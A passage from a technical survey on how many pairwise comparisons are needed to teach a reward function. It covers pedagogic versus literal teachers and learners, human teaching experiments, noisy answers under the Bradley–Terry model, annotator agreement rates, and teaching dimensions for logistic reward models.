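The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic learner is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal learner would. Second, when the learner is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. Third, the literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic learner would.

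The next table gives the share of correct outcomes in two of the examples. In the five-reward example, the literal person picks a pair at random, the pedagogic person always picks the most informative one, and the learner names a reward after one comparison. In the building game, the team succeeds if it builds the right shape.

| Person | Learner | Five rewards | Building game, 20% belief in the side shape |
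|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 85% | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 40% | 80% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 40% | 60% |

In the building game, a pragmatic robot does better on average than a literal one if more than half of the people who use it are pedagogic, so the order doesn't mean that a literal learner is always the better choice. The theorem only shows that being wrong in one direction is at least as bad as being wrong in the other.

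Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This argument is good when applied to the building game, where the person has only one move to correct the robot's prior belief. It is weaker for comparisons, because a teacher who finds that a literal learner is still unsure can show it another pair.

### What people do when asked to teach

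Ho and colleagues found that people change their behaviour to teach. In the first of two online experiments, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three goals. About half only had to reach the goal, while the others knew that a partner would watch their path and that their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people entered from the side that made their destination clearest. People who knew a partner would watch did so in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

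The second experiment is closer to teaching a reward function. Each of three tile colours in a grid was either safe or worth −2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Among 58 people, those doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went out of their way to visit safe colours and sometimes looped over them. The showing group returned to earlier positions 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. A standard learning algorithm that assumed both groups were simply doing the task recovered the reward more accurately from the showing group, so a literal learner can benefit from teaching without modelling the teacher's intent.

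The fitted values of α vary too much for a planner to take one from these data. Ho and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the eight rewards. For people who were showing, the best value was 1 for five of the rewards and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. Some of this variation may come from other parameters fitted at the same time, but the difference is large: a learner would be justified in holding 37% belief in R0 if the teacher's α were 1, and near certainty if it were 20.

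People who teach with informative examples may still use more of them than necessary. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 students to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each student first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". The concept is then a threshold on a line, so two examples at the boundary are enough to teach it. Although asked to use as few examples as they felt necessary, the students used about eight on average and up to 15. None started near the boundary, 20 started with the most graspable object, and six started with the least graspable.

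Khan and colleagues suggest that people picture a different learner. The objects in the photographs differ in many ways, such as size, colour and weight, and the robot might not know which one matters. Suppose the learner picks at random among all the single-feature thresholds that fit one positive and one negative example. If graspability is the only feature, two examples at the boundary leave no error, while two at the extremes leave an average error of 25%. If there are also nine irrelevant features, each differing between the two examples by a third of its range, the boundary examples leave an error of 50% and the extreme ones about 44%, because more of the thresholds that fit the extreme examples use graspability. A teacher who pictures this learner has more candidates to rule out than the planner does, so the planner's count of comparisons is too low for the way people teach.

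*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, by Cakmak and Thomaz, reports two experiments with a larger gap between optimal and human teaching. Participants built objects from two pieces, each with a colour, a shape and a size, and told a robot whether the result was a "house". A house has a pink triangle on top of a square, and the other three features don't matter. Five examples are enough. The teacher shows one house, then a second house in which all three irrelevant features have changed. The teacher then shows three objects that are not houses, each with just one relevant feature changed.

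Of 24 people who received no advice on how to teach, only six gave enough examples to leave a single candidate, and those six used 10.7 examples on average. Twenty-two of the 24 sensibly started with a house, but only two changed all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the non-house objects were as informative as possible.

In the second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated robot a concept without advice, and eight gave examples that identified it. All 20 then taught another concept. The researchers asked ten of them to use as few examples as possible, and only two of the ten identified the concept, because some stopped too early. The researchers explained the optimal strategy to the other ten in plain words. Three of them identified the concept, but only one did so in five examples. Most managed the two positive examples but lost track of which relevant features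 they had already changed. Teaching R0 to a literal learner requires similar tracking.

### Tests of learners that expect help

Milli and Dragan had literal and pragmatic robots infer the reward from the tile data of Ho and colleagues. The pragmatic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task, as the theorem predicts. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, although this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot used a leading model of a teacher from cognitive science, with parameters that earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations. It did better than the literal robot with simulated people who behaved exactly as the model assumes.

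One explanation is that people vary. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in other ways. The same mixture would matter more in the five-reward example. If 70% of teachers use α = 4 and the rest pick at random, one *a* answer justifies only 52% belief in R0, instead of 96%.

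A more accurate model of people does not necessarily help. When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted the demonstrations much better, its inferences didn't improve. In their small example of why this can happen, two rewards are equally likely beforehand, and people can send three messages. In the data, people send message 1 twice and message 2 once for the first reward, and message 2 twice and message 3 four times for the second.

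In one model of people, the second reward leads to message 2 with probability 1/3 and message 3 with probability 2/3, which matches the data exactly. Another model reverses these probabilities and predicts the messages less well. In both, the first reward leads to message 2 with probability 1/3. Messages 1 and 3 identify the reward under either model, so only message 2 is ambiguous. After message 2, the accurate model gives the two rewards equal probability, while the other makes the second twice as likely as the first, which happens to match the nine cases. The accurate model assigns probability 1/8 to all the correct rewards together, and the other assigns 4/27, or about 15%. (Milli and Dragan print 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the result, but their model gives 4/27.) A planner who chooses α because it best predicts which pairs people show should therefore also check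 how often the learner names the right reward.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) obtained a more favourable result in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*. People taught a program the rewards on 25-cell maps. At each step they saw the program's current estimate and ten arrows, each showing the right direction to move from one cell, and they picked the most helpful arrow. One version of the program learned only from the chosen arrow. The other also considered why the person had passed over the rest, and it learned significantly more on every map. This second version lost its advantage when the teacher picked arrows at random, because it treated the random choices as informative.

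The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. People in the map experiment chose from a short list and could see the program's remaining errors, so their choices may have been easier to predict than the free walks across coloured tiles in the other study. A planner using a pragmatic learner should probably offer teachers a short menu and show them the learner's current estimate.

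Experiments with artificial teachers can test the mechanism but can't show how people behave. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. During training, the pedagogic teacher received an extra reward whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. When two goals were easy to confuse, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a naive teacher. The next table shows the learner's accuracy at inferring the goal multiplied by its accuracy at reaching it.

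| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The pragmatic learner does well even with a naive teacher. This does not contradict the theorem of Milli and Dragan, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning in this experiment. The learner gets an extra reward for recognising its own goals from its own movements and has no model of how the teacher chooses, so it has no assumption about the teacher that could be wrong.

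*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a simpler game by the same researchers, in which the learner does reason about the teacher's choices, but only after checking them. The teacher draws balls from a bucket in which purple is the most common colour. If the teacher picks purple less often than expected five times in a row, the learner concludes that purple balls don't help to reach a goal. Learners that did this benefited if the teacher was pedagogic. A reward learner could similarly wait for evidence that the teacher is not choosing pairs at random, though the extra comparisons might offset much of the saving.

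### From labels and demonstrations to pairs

None of these experiments had people choose pairs of outcomes. Khan and colleagues used labelled examples, as did Cakmak and Thomaz. Yuan and colleagues used arrows, and the others used demonstrations.

The results for labels apply most directly to comparisons, because a label is equivalent to a comparison with a fixed reference outcome, as in the earlier example of acceptable rectangles. If people need eight labels when two would be enough, they will probably also exceed the teaching dimension when they choose comparisons with a fixed reference. Choosing freely among all pairs may be even harder, since 31 objects make 465 pairs. An arrow, like any demonstrated action, is equivalent to several comparisons.

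The literal meaning of a demonstration depends on how the person chose it. For example, a learner that assumes efficient behaviour could conclude that someone who loops over safe tiles gets a reward for looping. A correctly answered comparison means the same thing regardless of who picked it or why, so a learner that reads comparisons literally rules out the true reward only if an answer is wrong. The case for reading people literally is therefore stronger for comparisons than for the demonstrations that Milli and Dragan studied.

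### Letting the learner ask the rest

The failures in the "house" task suggest that teacher and learner should divide the work. People were good at choosing the first two examples, which a learner can't do efficiently because it doesn't know which features are irrelevant. They were poor at changing the relevant features one by one, which a learner can do by itself. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, therefore asked ten people to give the first two examples and then press a button marked "Any questions?" until the learner had no more questions. All ten taught the concept completely, with an optimal or nearly optimal number of examples. Another ten, who could use the button as they liked but were given no strategy, did not teach optimally. Cakmak and Thomaz further developed the idea of guiding human teachers in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine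 learners* (2014).

In the five-reward example, a helpful teacher shows the exception if there is one, or any pair if there isn't. After an *a* answer, the learner can treat R0 as its best guess but still ask about the other three pairs. With a helpful teacher, this takes 1.6 comparisons on average, the same as for a literal learner. If the teacher's first pair was random, the average rises to 2.8, the same as when the learner picks every pair. The learner still identifies the right reward.

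## Budgeting for answers that are sometimes wrong

Suppose each answer in the five-reward example is right only 80% of the time, independently of the others, and R0 is the true reward. If the teacher shows each of the four single pairs once, all four answers are right only 41% of the time. Exactly one answer is wrong another 41% of the time, and the learner then picks one of R1 to R4. In the remaining 18% of cases, two or more answers are wrong and the version space is empty. Further comparisons make R0 less likely to remain in the version space, and after 20 answers the probability that it does is about 1%.

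### Asking each question several times

The simplest remedy is to ask about each pair k times and use the majority answer. If each answer is right with probability p, the majority can be wrong only if the share of right answers falls from its expected value of p to one half or less. Hoeffding's bound, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2k(p - 1/2)^2}.$$

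With m pairs and a total error of at most δ, each pair may contribute δ/m. Solving for k gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2(p - 1/2)^2}.$$

For four pairs, 80% accuracy and a total error of 5%, this is 4.38/0.18, or 24.3, so the planner needs 25 repeats of each pair, or 100 comparisons in all. At 60% accuracy, each pair would need 220 repeats.

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, derive the same bound for a single pair. They then restate it using the difference between the two items' chances of winning, but the restated bound gives a count four times too small. A planner who used the restated bound here would ask each question seven times and have a 13% chance of error instead of 5%.

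Hoeffding's bound overestimates the number of repeats needed. An exact binomial calculation shows that 11 repeats of each pair, 44 comparisons in all, keep the total error below 5%. This can still be wasteful, because the plan uses all 11 repeats even when the first eight answers agree.

### Weighing the evidence

The second remedy keeps every candidate and tracks how well each one explains the answers. The likelihood ratio of the target to a rival is the probability of the answers under the target divided by their probability under the rival. Suppose answers are 80% accurate. If the two candidates disagree on a pair, an answer that supports the target multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an answer that supports the rival divides it by 4. If they agree on the pair, the ratio doesn't change.

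Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. When the target is true, one comparison on which the two disagree adds on average

$$D = (2p - 1)\ln\frac{p}{1 - p},$$

which is 0.83 at 80% accuracy. In general, the average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities under the two candidates. We can write it as D_x(R, R′) for pair x, target R and rival R′.

A natural goal is a likelihood ratio of 1/δ against every rival, or 20 to 1 for δ = 5%. If a rival is actually true, the chance that the answers ever favour the target this strongly is at most δ. The noisy counterpart of a teaching set is then a number of repeats n_x for each pair, chosen to

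$$\text{minimise } \sum_x n_x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x n_x D_x(R, R') \ge \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ for every rival } R', \quad n_x \ge 0.$$

This linear program is a set cover problem with two changes. Each pair covers a rival by an amount D_x(R, R′), which is zero if both candidates predict the same answer probabilities, and the planner may repeat a pair a fractional number of times. If every answer is equally accurate, the pairs that cover a rival need ln(1/δ)/D repeats in total, which is 3.6 when answers are 80% accurate and the allowed error probability δ is 5%.

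Giving pairs fractional weights can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose a target has three rivals, and each of three pairs covers a different two of them. Without errors, the teacher needs two pairs. With errors, using only two pairs takes 7.2 comparisons, but spreading the repeats evenly over all three takes 5.4, because every answer counts against two rivals. The linear program is also easy to solve, unlike the search for a smallest teaching set.

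For R0, each pair covers only one rival, so the count is 4 × 3.6, or about 14. For each of the other four rewards, the exceptional pair covers all the rivals, so the count is about 4.

### How far to trust these counts

The figures of 14 and 4 are leading-order values, meaning that they include only the term that dominates as the permitted error approaches zero. They come from sequential hypothesis testing, the theory of collecting evidence until it is strong enough to choose between hypotheses. Abraham Wald studied the case of two hypotheses, and Herman Chernoff extended the theory to an experimenter who also chooses what to measure. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, give the leading term in a form equivalent to

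$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\max_\lambda \min_{R'} \sum_x \lambda_x D_x(R, R')},$$

where λ_x is the share of comparisons spent on pair x. This equals the optimum of the linear program, since n_x is the total count multiplied by λ_x. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same rule in another setting. It stops when the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln(1/δ), and the average count divided by ln(1/δ) tends to a constant.

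At an error of 5%, the neglected terms matter. Suppose all five rewards start out equally likely, and the comparisons continue until the learner is 95% sure of R0. The *a* answers must lead by three on three of the pairs and by four on the last, a total lead of 13. Each comparison adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the lead on average, so R0 takes about 22 comparisons, compared with 14 when the terms are neglected. Each of the other rewards takes about 7 instead of 4. At a permitted error of one in a million, the two figures for R0 are 73 and 66, which are proportionally much closer.

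Stopping when the evidence is sufficient therefore takes about half as many comparisons as the fixed plan's 44. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) compares fixed plans, plans that only choose when to stop, and plans that also choose what to ask next. For all three, the count grows with the logarithm of the penalty for an error, but at different rates.

A learner can come close to the teacher's count when the permitted error δ is tiny. In Chernoff's scheme, the learner picks the currently most likely candidate and asks the questions that would best teach that candidate. Naghshvar and Javidi prove that a version of this scheme matches the leading term of the teacher's count, because the number of questions needed to find the right candidate doesn't grow as δ shrinks.

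The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of candidates. For rankings of ten items, the linear program gives 32 comparisons at 80% accuracy and 5% error. But an answer that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, and a ranking contains 21.8 bits. An information bound that Naghshvar and Javidi also use shows that a learner that picks its own pairs needs at least 73 comparisons on average, even if it may be wrong 5% of the time. A planner with many candidates should compute both figures and use the larger one as the minimum.

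*Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Gan, Jia and Li, 2021) gives a practical method for long lists of candidates. For each possible target, the algorithm needs a fixed amount of evidence against every rival, and it repeatedly picks the comparison that supplies the largest share of the evidence still missing. Its guarantee relative to the best plan worsens only slowly as the list grows and doesn't depend on the number of pairs, but it does worsen if some pairs separate candidates only weakly. Gan and colleagues first tried repeating every question until its answer was nearly certain and then proceeding as if there were no errors, but this gave a weaker guarantee when the permitted error is very small.

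### Close calls under the Bradley–Terry model

People don't make equally many mistakes on every pair. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability of an answer depend on the gap in reward:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(y))}}.$$

If the gap is zero, each answer has a 50% probability. The better outcome is chosen 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 99.3% of the time if it is 5. Comparisons with small gaps can make up much of a dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 answers from this model, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free answer.

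When answers can be wrong, two pairs that would be equally useful without errors can require very different numbers of comparisons. Suppose the delivery robot's true weights are (3, 1) and the only rival is (1, 3). A pair with the feature difference (1, −1) has a gap of 2 under the true weights and −2 under the rival. Another pair, with the difference (0.05, −0.05), has gaps of 0.1 and −0.1. One error-free answer on either pair rules out the rival. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first pair requires about 2 comparisons to leading order and the second about 600. A teacher should therefore prefer pairs whose gaps under the true weights and the rival are far apart.

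This is a problem for the teaching sets of linear rewards. The pairs that bound a cell have planes close to the true weights, so their two outcomes often have nearly equal rewards. In the earlier example of 100 evenly spaced lines and two features, two error-free comparisons identify any cell. But if the weight vector has length 5 and lies midway between its two lines, and all feature differences have length 1, the better outcome in each bounding pair wins only 52% of the time. Ruling out weights of the same length just across either line then takes about 3,900 comparisons.

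A planner should rarely use this many comparisons on such a pair, since a wrong choice loses less than 0.08 of reward. It is usually better to group candidates that differ only on such pairs, just as one groups candidates that lead to the same behaviour.

The five-reward example becomes easier under this model. Under R0, a1 is worth 1 more than b1, so it wins 73% of the time. Under R1, a1 is worth 5 less than b1 and wins 0.7% of the time. One *a* answer therefore multiplies the odds of R0 against R1 by 109, while a *b* answer divides them by 3.7. To leading order, R0 needs about 4 comparisons and each of the others about 2. These counts now depend largely on the sizes of the rewards. If the exceptional b were worth 2 instead of 5, R0 would need about 12 comparisons.

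### What the frequencies reveal about scale

The frequencies of noisy answers can show how large a reward gap is, which error-free answers can't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first outcome wins. For example, if one outcome wins 80% of the time, its reward is higher by about 1.4.

Two versions of R1, with b1 worth 5 or 2, had identical rows on the four-pair menu. When answers are sometimes wrong, a1 should beat b1 0.7% of the time under the first version and 12% under the second. Repeating this comparison can therefore separate them. To leading order, this takes about 30 answers if the first version is true and 13 if the second is.

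This scale is only relative to how error-prone the person is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, mention a variant with a "temperature" that divides the rewards, and set it to 1. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore give the same answers as a careless person with strong ones, so the planner needs separate evidence of reliability to tell them apart.

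Large gaps are also hard to measure, because the answers become nearly unanimous. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for estimated weights shows this, since the number of comparisons it requires grows with the largest gap the assumptions allow, as well as in proportion to the number of features. Raising the largest allowed gap from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870, although a particular dataset may need far fewer.

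Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, define a *noisy teaching dimension* for learners that must predict answer frequencies. By Hoeffding's bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers about one pair are enough to get within ε of the true frequency with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 185 answers for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%. But a teacher who sees the answers arrive can stop as soon as the observed frequency is close to the true one. If the learner knows that the teacher does this, the average number of answers grows only like 1/ε. Walsh and Goschin proved this for normally distributed noise and found the same pattern in simulations of coin flips.

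### Learners that pick noisy comparisons

A learner should ask questions whose answers it can't predict, but it learns little when the person finds the two options nearly equal. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) therefore look for pairs whose answers the learner can't predict but the person probably finds easy. Like Jamieson and Nowak, they assume that the person has an unknown ideal point. Their learner picks a pair for which it estimates that both answers are equally likely, but the ideal point is probably far from the boundary between the two answers. If a learner estimates that the robot's weights are equally likely to be (3, 1) and (1, 3), it can't predict the answer to either of the two pairs above, but only the pair with the gap of 2 is easy for the owner.

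Canal and colleagues also prove that, in d dimensions, any method of choosing pairs needs at least about d further comparisons to halve the typical error, even if every answer is right. If no answer is more than 80% reliable, the same argument gives a minimum of about 3.6d.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends asking about near-ties, which seems to be the opposite advice. Its learner has a stricter goal, which is to predict the more likely answer for every pair on the menu. For each pair, the learner keeps a range of plausible reward gaps. If the whole range is above or below zero, the answer is settled, however wide the range is. The greedy learner asks about the pair whose range would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

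They compare this greedy learner with one that tries to reduce all uncertainty by asking about the pair with the widest range. Suppose there are d features, each pair tests one of them, and all the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. The widest-range learner needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons, while the greedy learner needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy learner needs fewer because it doesn't measure the 99 easy features as precisely as the hard one.

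Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound with the same form as the linear program, but with ln(1/(2.4δ)) in place of ln(1/δ). Their argument implies that any method needs at least about 10 comparisons on average for R0 at 80% accuracy and 5% error.

The number of comparisons needed to rank items depends on how close their scores are. Heckel and colleagues define an item's score as the probability that it beats another item chosen at random. Their algorithm compares each item with random opponents until its score clearly places it in one group, such as the top ten. Each item needs on the order of 1/gap² comparisons, where the gap is the distance from its score to the nearest score in a neighbouring group. If every comparison has some minimum chance of going either way, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

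With 100 items and evenly spaced scores, an active learner needs on the order of 10,000 comparisons to find a top group, while fixing the pairs in advance takes on the order of a million. The active learner saves comparisons by quickly dropping items far from the group's boundary. In a full ranking of the same items, every item has a close neighbour, so the formula implies little saving.

Under the same condition on the answers, knowing that they follow the Bradley–Terry model reduces the order of these counts by at most a logarithmic factor. It can help much more when the answers are almost certain, because the problem then resembles ordinary sorting. But relying on the model is risky. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the Bradley–Terry probabilities for ten items with random ones, two algorithms that depend on such structure often failed to find the best item, while their own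 algorithm still succeeded.

The compared pairs must also connect the outcomes well. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes the number of comparisons needed as depending on the reward gaps and on this connectivity. If people only compare outcomes within two separate groups, even knowing the exact preference frequencies doesn't show which group is better, unless shared features connect them.

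### How often people agree

A planner needs an estimate of accuracy to use these formulas. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called one slightly better. This fits the prediction that judgments are noisier when the options are close in quality.

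Different people agree with each other at similar rates. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that its two authors agreed on 69.6% of 204 comparisons, ranging from 55% on those an automated judge found hardest to 82% on those it found clearest. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76% agreement for annotators OpenAI had selected for high agreement, and 63% for Anthropic's annotators. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

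Accuracy can be estimated from how often answers agree, but the two are not the same. If two answers are each right with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The next table gives accuracy estimates based on this formula, then the leading-order counts for the five-reward example at 5% error.

| Judgments | Agreement | Implied accuracy | R0 | R1 to R4, each |
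|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selected annotators | 76% | 86% | 9 | 2 |
| Two authors, 204 comparisons | 69.6% | 81% | 13 | 3 |
| Same people after three days | 68% | 80% | 14 | 4 |
| Anthropic's annotators | 63% | 75% | 21 | 5 |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 56% | 67% | 48 | 12 |

An accuracy of 80% is therefore a reasonable assumption for many comparisons of text. Reported consistency is much higher for some datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 human comparisons, reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This statistic corrects for chance and penalises small disagreements about strength of preference less than large ones, so it doesn't convert directly into accuracy.

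The conversion in the table also assumes one right answer and independent errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that inconsistency is often systematic. People may form a preference on the spot, influenced by the wording or the order of the options, or may have no preference at all. In the two datasets of human judgments they studied, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

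Repetition can't correct an error that most answers share. If the wording leads 60% of people to the wrong answer, collecting more votes only makes the learner more certain of it. A planner should therefore vary the wording and order of repeated questions and spread them over several days. These steps still don't detect people who consistently misunderstand the question, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the planner meant "supportive".

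The same problem arises when a language model answers in place of people, and choosing the most informative pairs can make it worse. Suppose the model favours long responses on some topics and short ones on others, so that its errors cancel over a random sample. If the learner chooses mostly pairs from one kind of topic because they are more informative, the errors may no longer cancel. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns of this effect, which can move the estimated reward away from what people want.

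## Counting comparisons for a learner that fits a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model by writing down a reward function with adjustable weights, rather than by crossing candidates off a list. A program then changes the weights to minimise a *loss*, which is high when the reward function predicts the collected answers badly. Developers often add a *regulariser*, a penalty on large weights, so that the program settles on one reward function even if many others fit the answers. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the loss and the regulariser as well as on the menu.

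*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) shows how much the number of examples depends on the learner when the target is a threshold that can be any real number. A literal learner cannot identify the threshold from finitely many examples, but a support vector machine needs only two, because it puts the threshold halfway between the two closest examples with opposite answers.

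### A linear reward model as logistic regression

Take a linear reward with weights w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which makes answers more reliable as the gap in reward grows, outcome x beats outcome y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·z)), where z is the feature difference. If we always subtract the loser's features from the winner's, the loss for n comparisons is

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1 + e^{-w\cdot z_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

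Each term of the sum is large when the weights give the observed answer a low probability. The last term, the regulariser, penalises large weights. In it, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers, with feature differences as its inputs. Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant to w·z. A reward model doesn't need one, because a constant added to the reward cancels in every comparison. A constant added to the difference would mean people favour whichever outcome they see first.

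### Nine copies of one comparison

Suppose a teacher wants the learner to end up with exactly the weights w and can make up a pair with any feature difference. At the minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\lambda w = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{1 + e^{w\cdot z_i}}.$$

The regulariser pulls the weights towards zero, and each comparison pulls them in the direction of its z. A comparison's pull is weak if the model already predicts its answer, because the pull is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(w·z)), the probability that the model gives to the opposite answer.

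Now multiply both sides by w, and write tᵢ for w·zᵢ, the reward gap in pair i:

$$\lambda\|w\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i}{1 + e^{t_i}}.$$

The function t/(1 + e^t) has a maximum of about 0.2785, at a gap of about 1.28. The right-hand side is therefore at most 0.2785n, so the teacher needs at least λ‖w‖²/0.2785 comparisons, whichever pairs it builds.

That many are also enough. The teacher points z along w, chooses its length so that each copy contributes exactly λ‖w‖²/n, and shows n copies. Both sides of the gradient equation then balance, and the regulariser ensures that the loss has only one minimum. The count is therefore

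$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|w\|^2}{0.2785}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the delivery robot's weights are (3, 4), then ‖w‖² is 25. With λ = 0.1, the count is 2.5/0.2785 = 8.98, which rounds up to nine comparisons. All nine are copies of one pair, with a feature difference of (0.144, 0.192) and a reward gap of 1.2. A more extreme pair, with a gap of 5, would take about 75 copies because the model already predicts the answer with near certainty.

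The count of nine assumes that every answer favours the same route, as when a teacher writes the answers or a person makes no mistakes. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick the better route only 77% of the time at this gap, so the chance of nine such answers in a row is about 9%. If the answers arrive at the rates the model predicts, the gradients from right and wrong answers cancel on average at the true weights. Only the regulariser then shifts the weights, so the fitted weights tend to be too small, though less so as the data grow.

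### What the count depends on

Liu and Zhu give formulas for two other losses. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, stops penalising an answer once the model predicts it by a sufficient margin. Squared error is for a learner that receives a numerical measure of how much better one outcome is. The table gives the count for ‖w‖² = 25.

| Loss | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
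| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Hinge | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One comparison is enough under the logistic or hinge loss if only the order of outcomes matters. A single pair along (3, 4) gives fitted weights in the ratio 3 to 4, which rank every pair of outcomes correctly. The scale of the weights matters when developers later balance the reward against another goal, such as keeping a language model close to its original behaviour.

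The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. The regulariser keeps the weights at zero in every direction that no comparison tests, so the teacher doesn't have to rule those directions out. It acts like the learner's order over candidates in preference-based teaching, with small weights ranked first. If the regulariser leaves some weights unpenalised, the number of features matters again. Liu and Zhu prove that with ten features, six of them penalised, at least five comparisons are necessary if the target has a nonzero weight among those six.

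### When the pairs must come from a menu

Liu and Zhu's lower bound also holds when the teacher must choose from a fixed set of pairs, a case they do not study, because its proof allows any pairs. But such a set seldom contains a pair whose feature difference points exactly along the target weights. Without one, the teacher has to combine several pairs whose effects on the learned weights add up to the right direction, and with d features this can take d different pairs.

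In the linear version of the five-reward example, a1 to a4 have the features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), and the features of every b are all zero. The weights of R0 are (0, 0, 1). If the learner sees that a1 beats b1 and a3 beats b3, the two comparisons have opposite effects on the first weight, which stays at zero. With λ = 0.1, the fitted weights are about (0, 0, 2.1), which predict all four answers correctly. Two comparisons are therefore enough to teach this learner R0's answers, while a literal learner needs four. One comparison is not enough, because if the learner sees only that a1 beats b1, its first and third weights are equal and it predicts a tie between a3 and b3.

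Teaching each of the other four rewards takes three comparisons, the same number a literal learner needs when any weights are possible. For R1, the teacher can show once that b1 beats a1 and twice that a3 beats b3.

The third weight comes out at 2.1 instead of 1, and more correct answers raise it further. No selection from this menu gives exactly (0, 0, 1) at this λ, but a single made-up pair with the difference (0, 0, 0.225) would.

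If nobody chooses the pairs, the number of features matters even more. Under the error bound of Zhu and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features. That bound covers only the average error over the pairs in the data, and the response with the highest fitted reward may rarely appear in those pairs. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that picks this response loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons it has. An agent that first subtracts the uncertainty from each reward estimate avoids this, and with d features and n comparisons its loss falls in proportion to √(d/n) if the data cover the good responses well enough.

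### Leading a learner to a chosen policy

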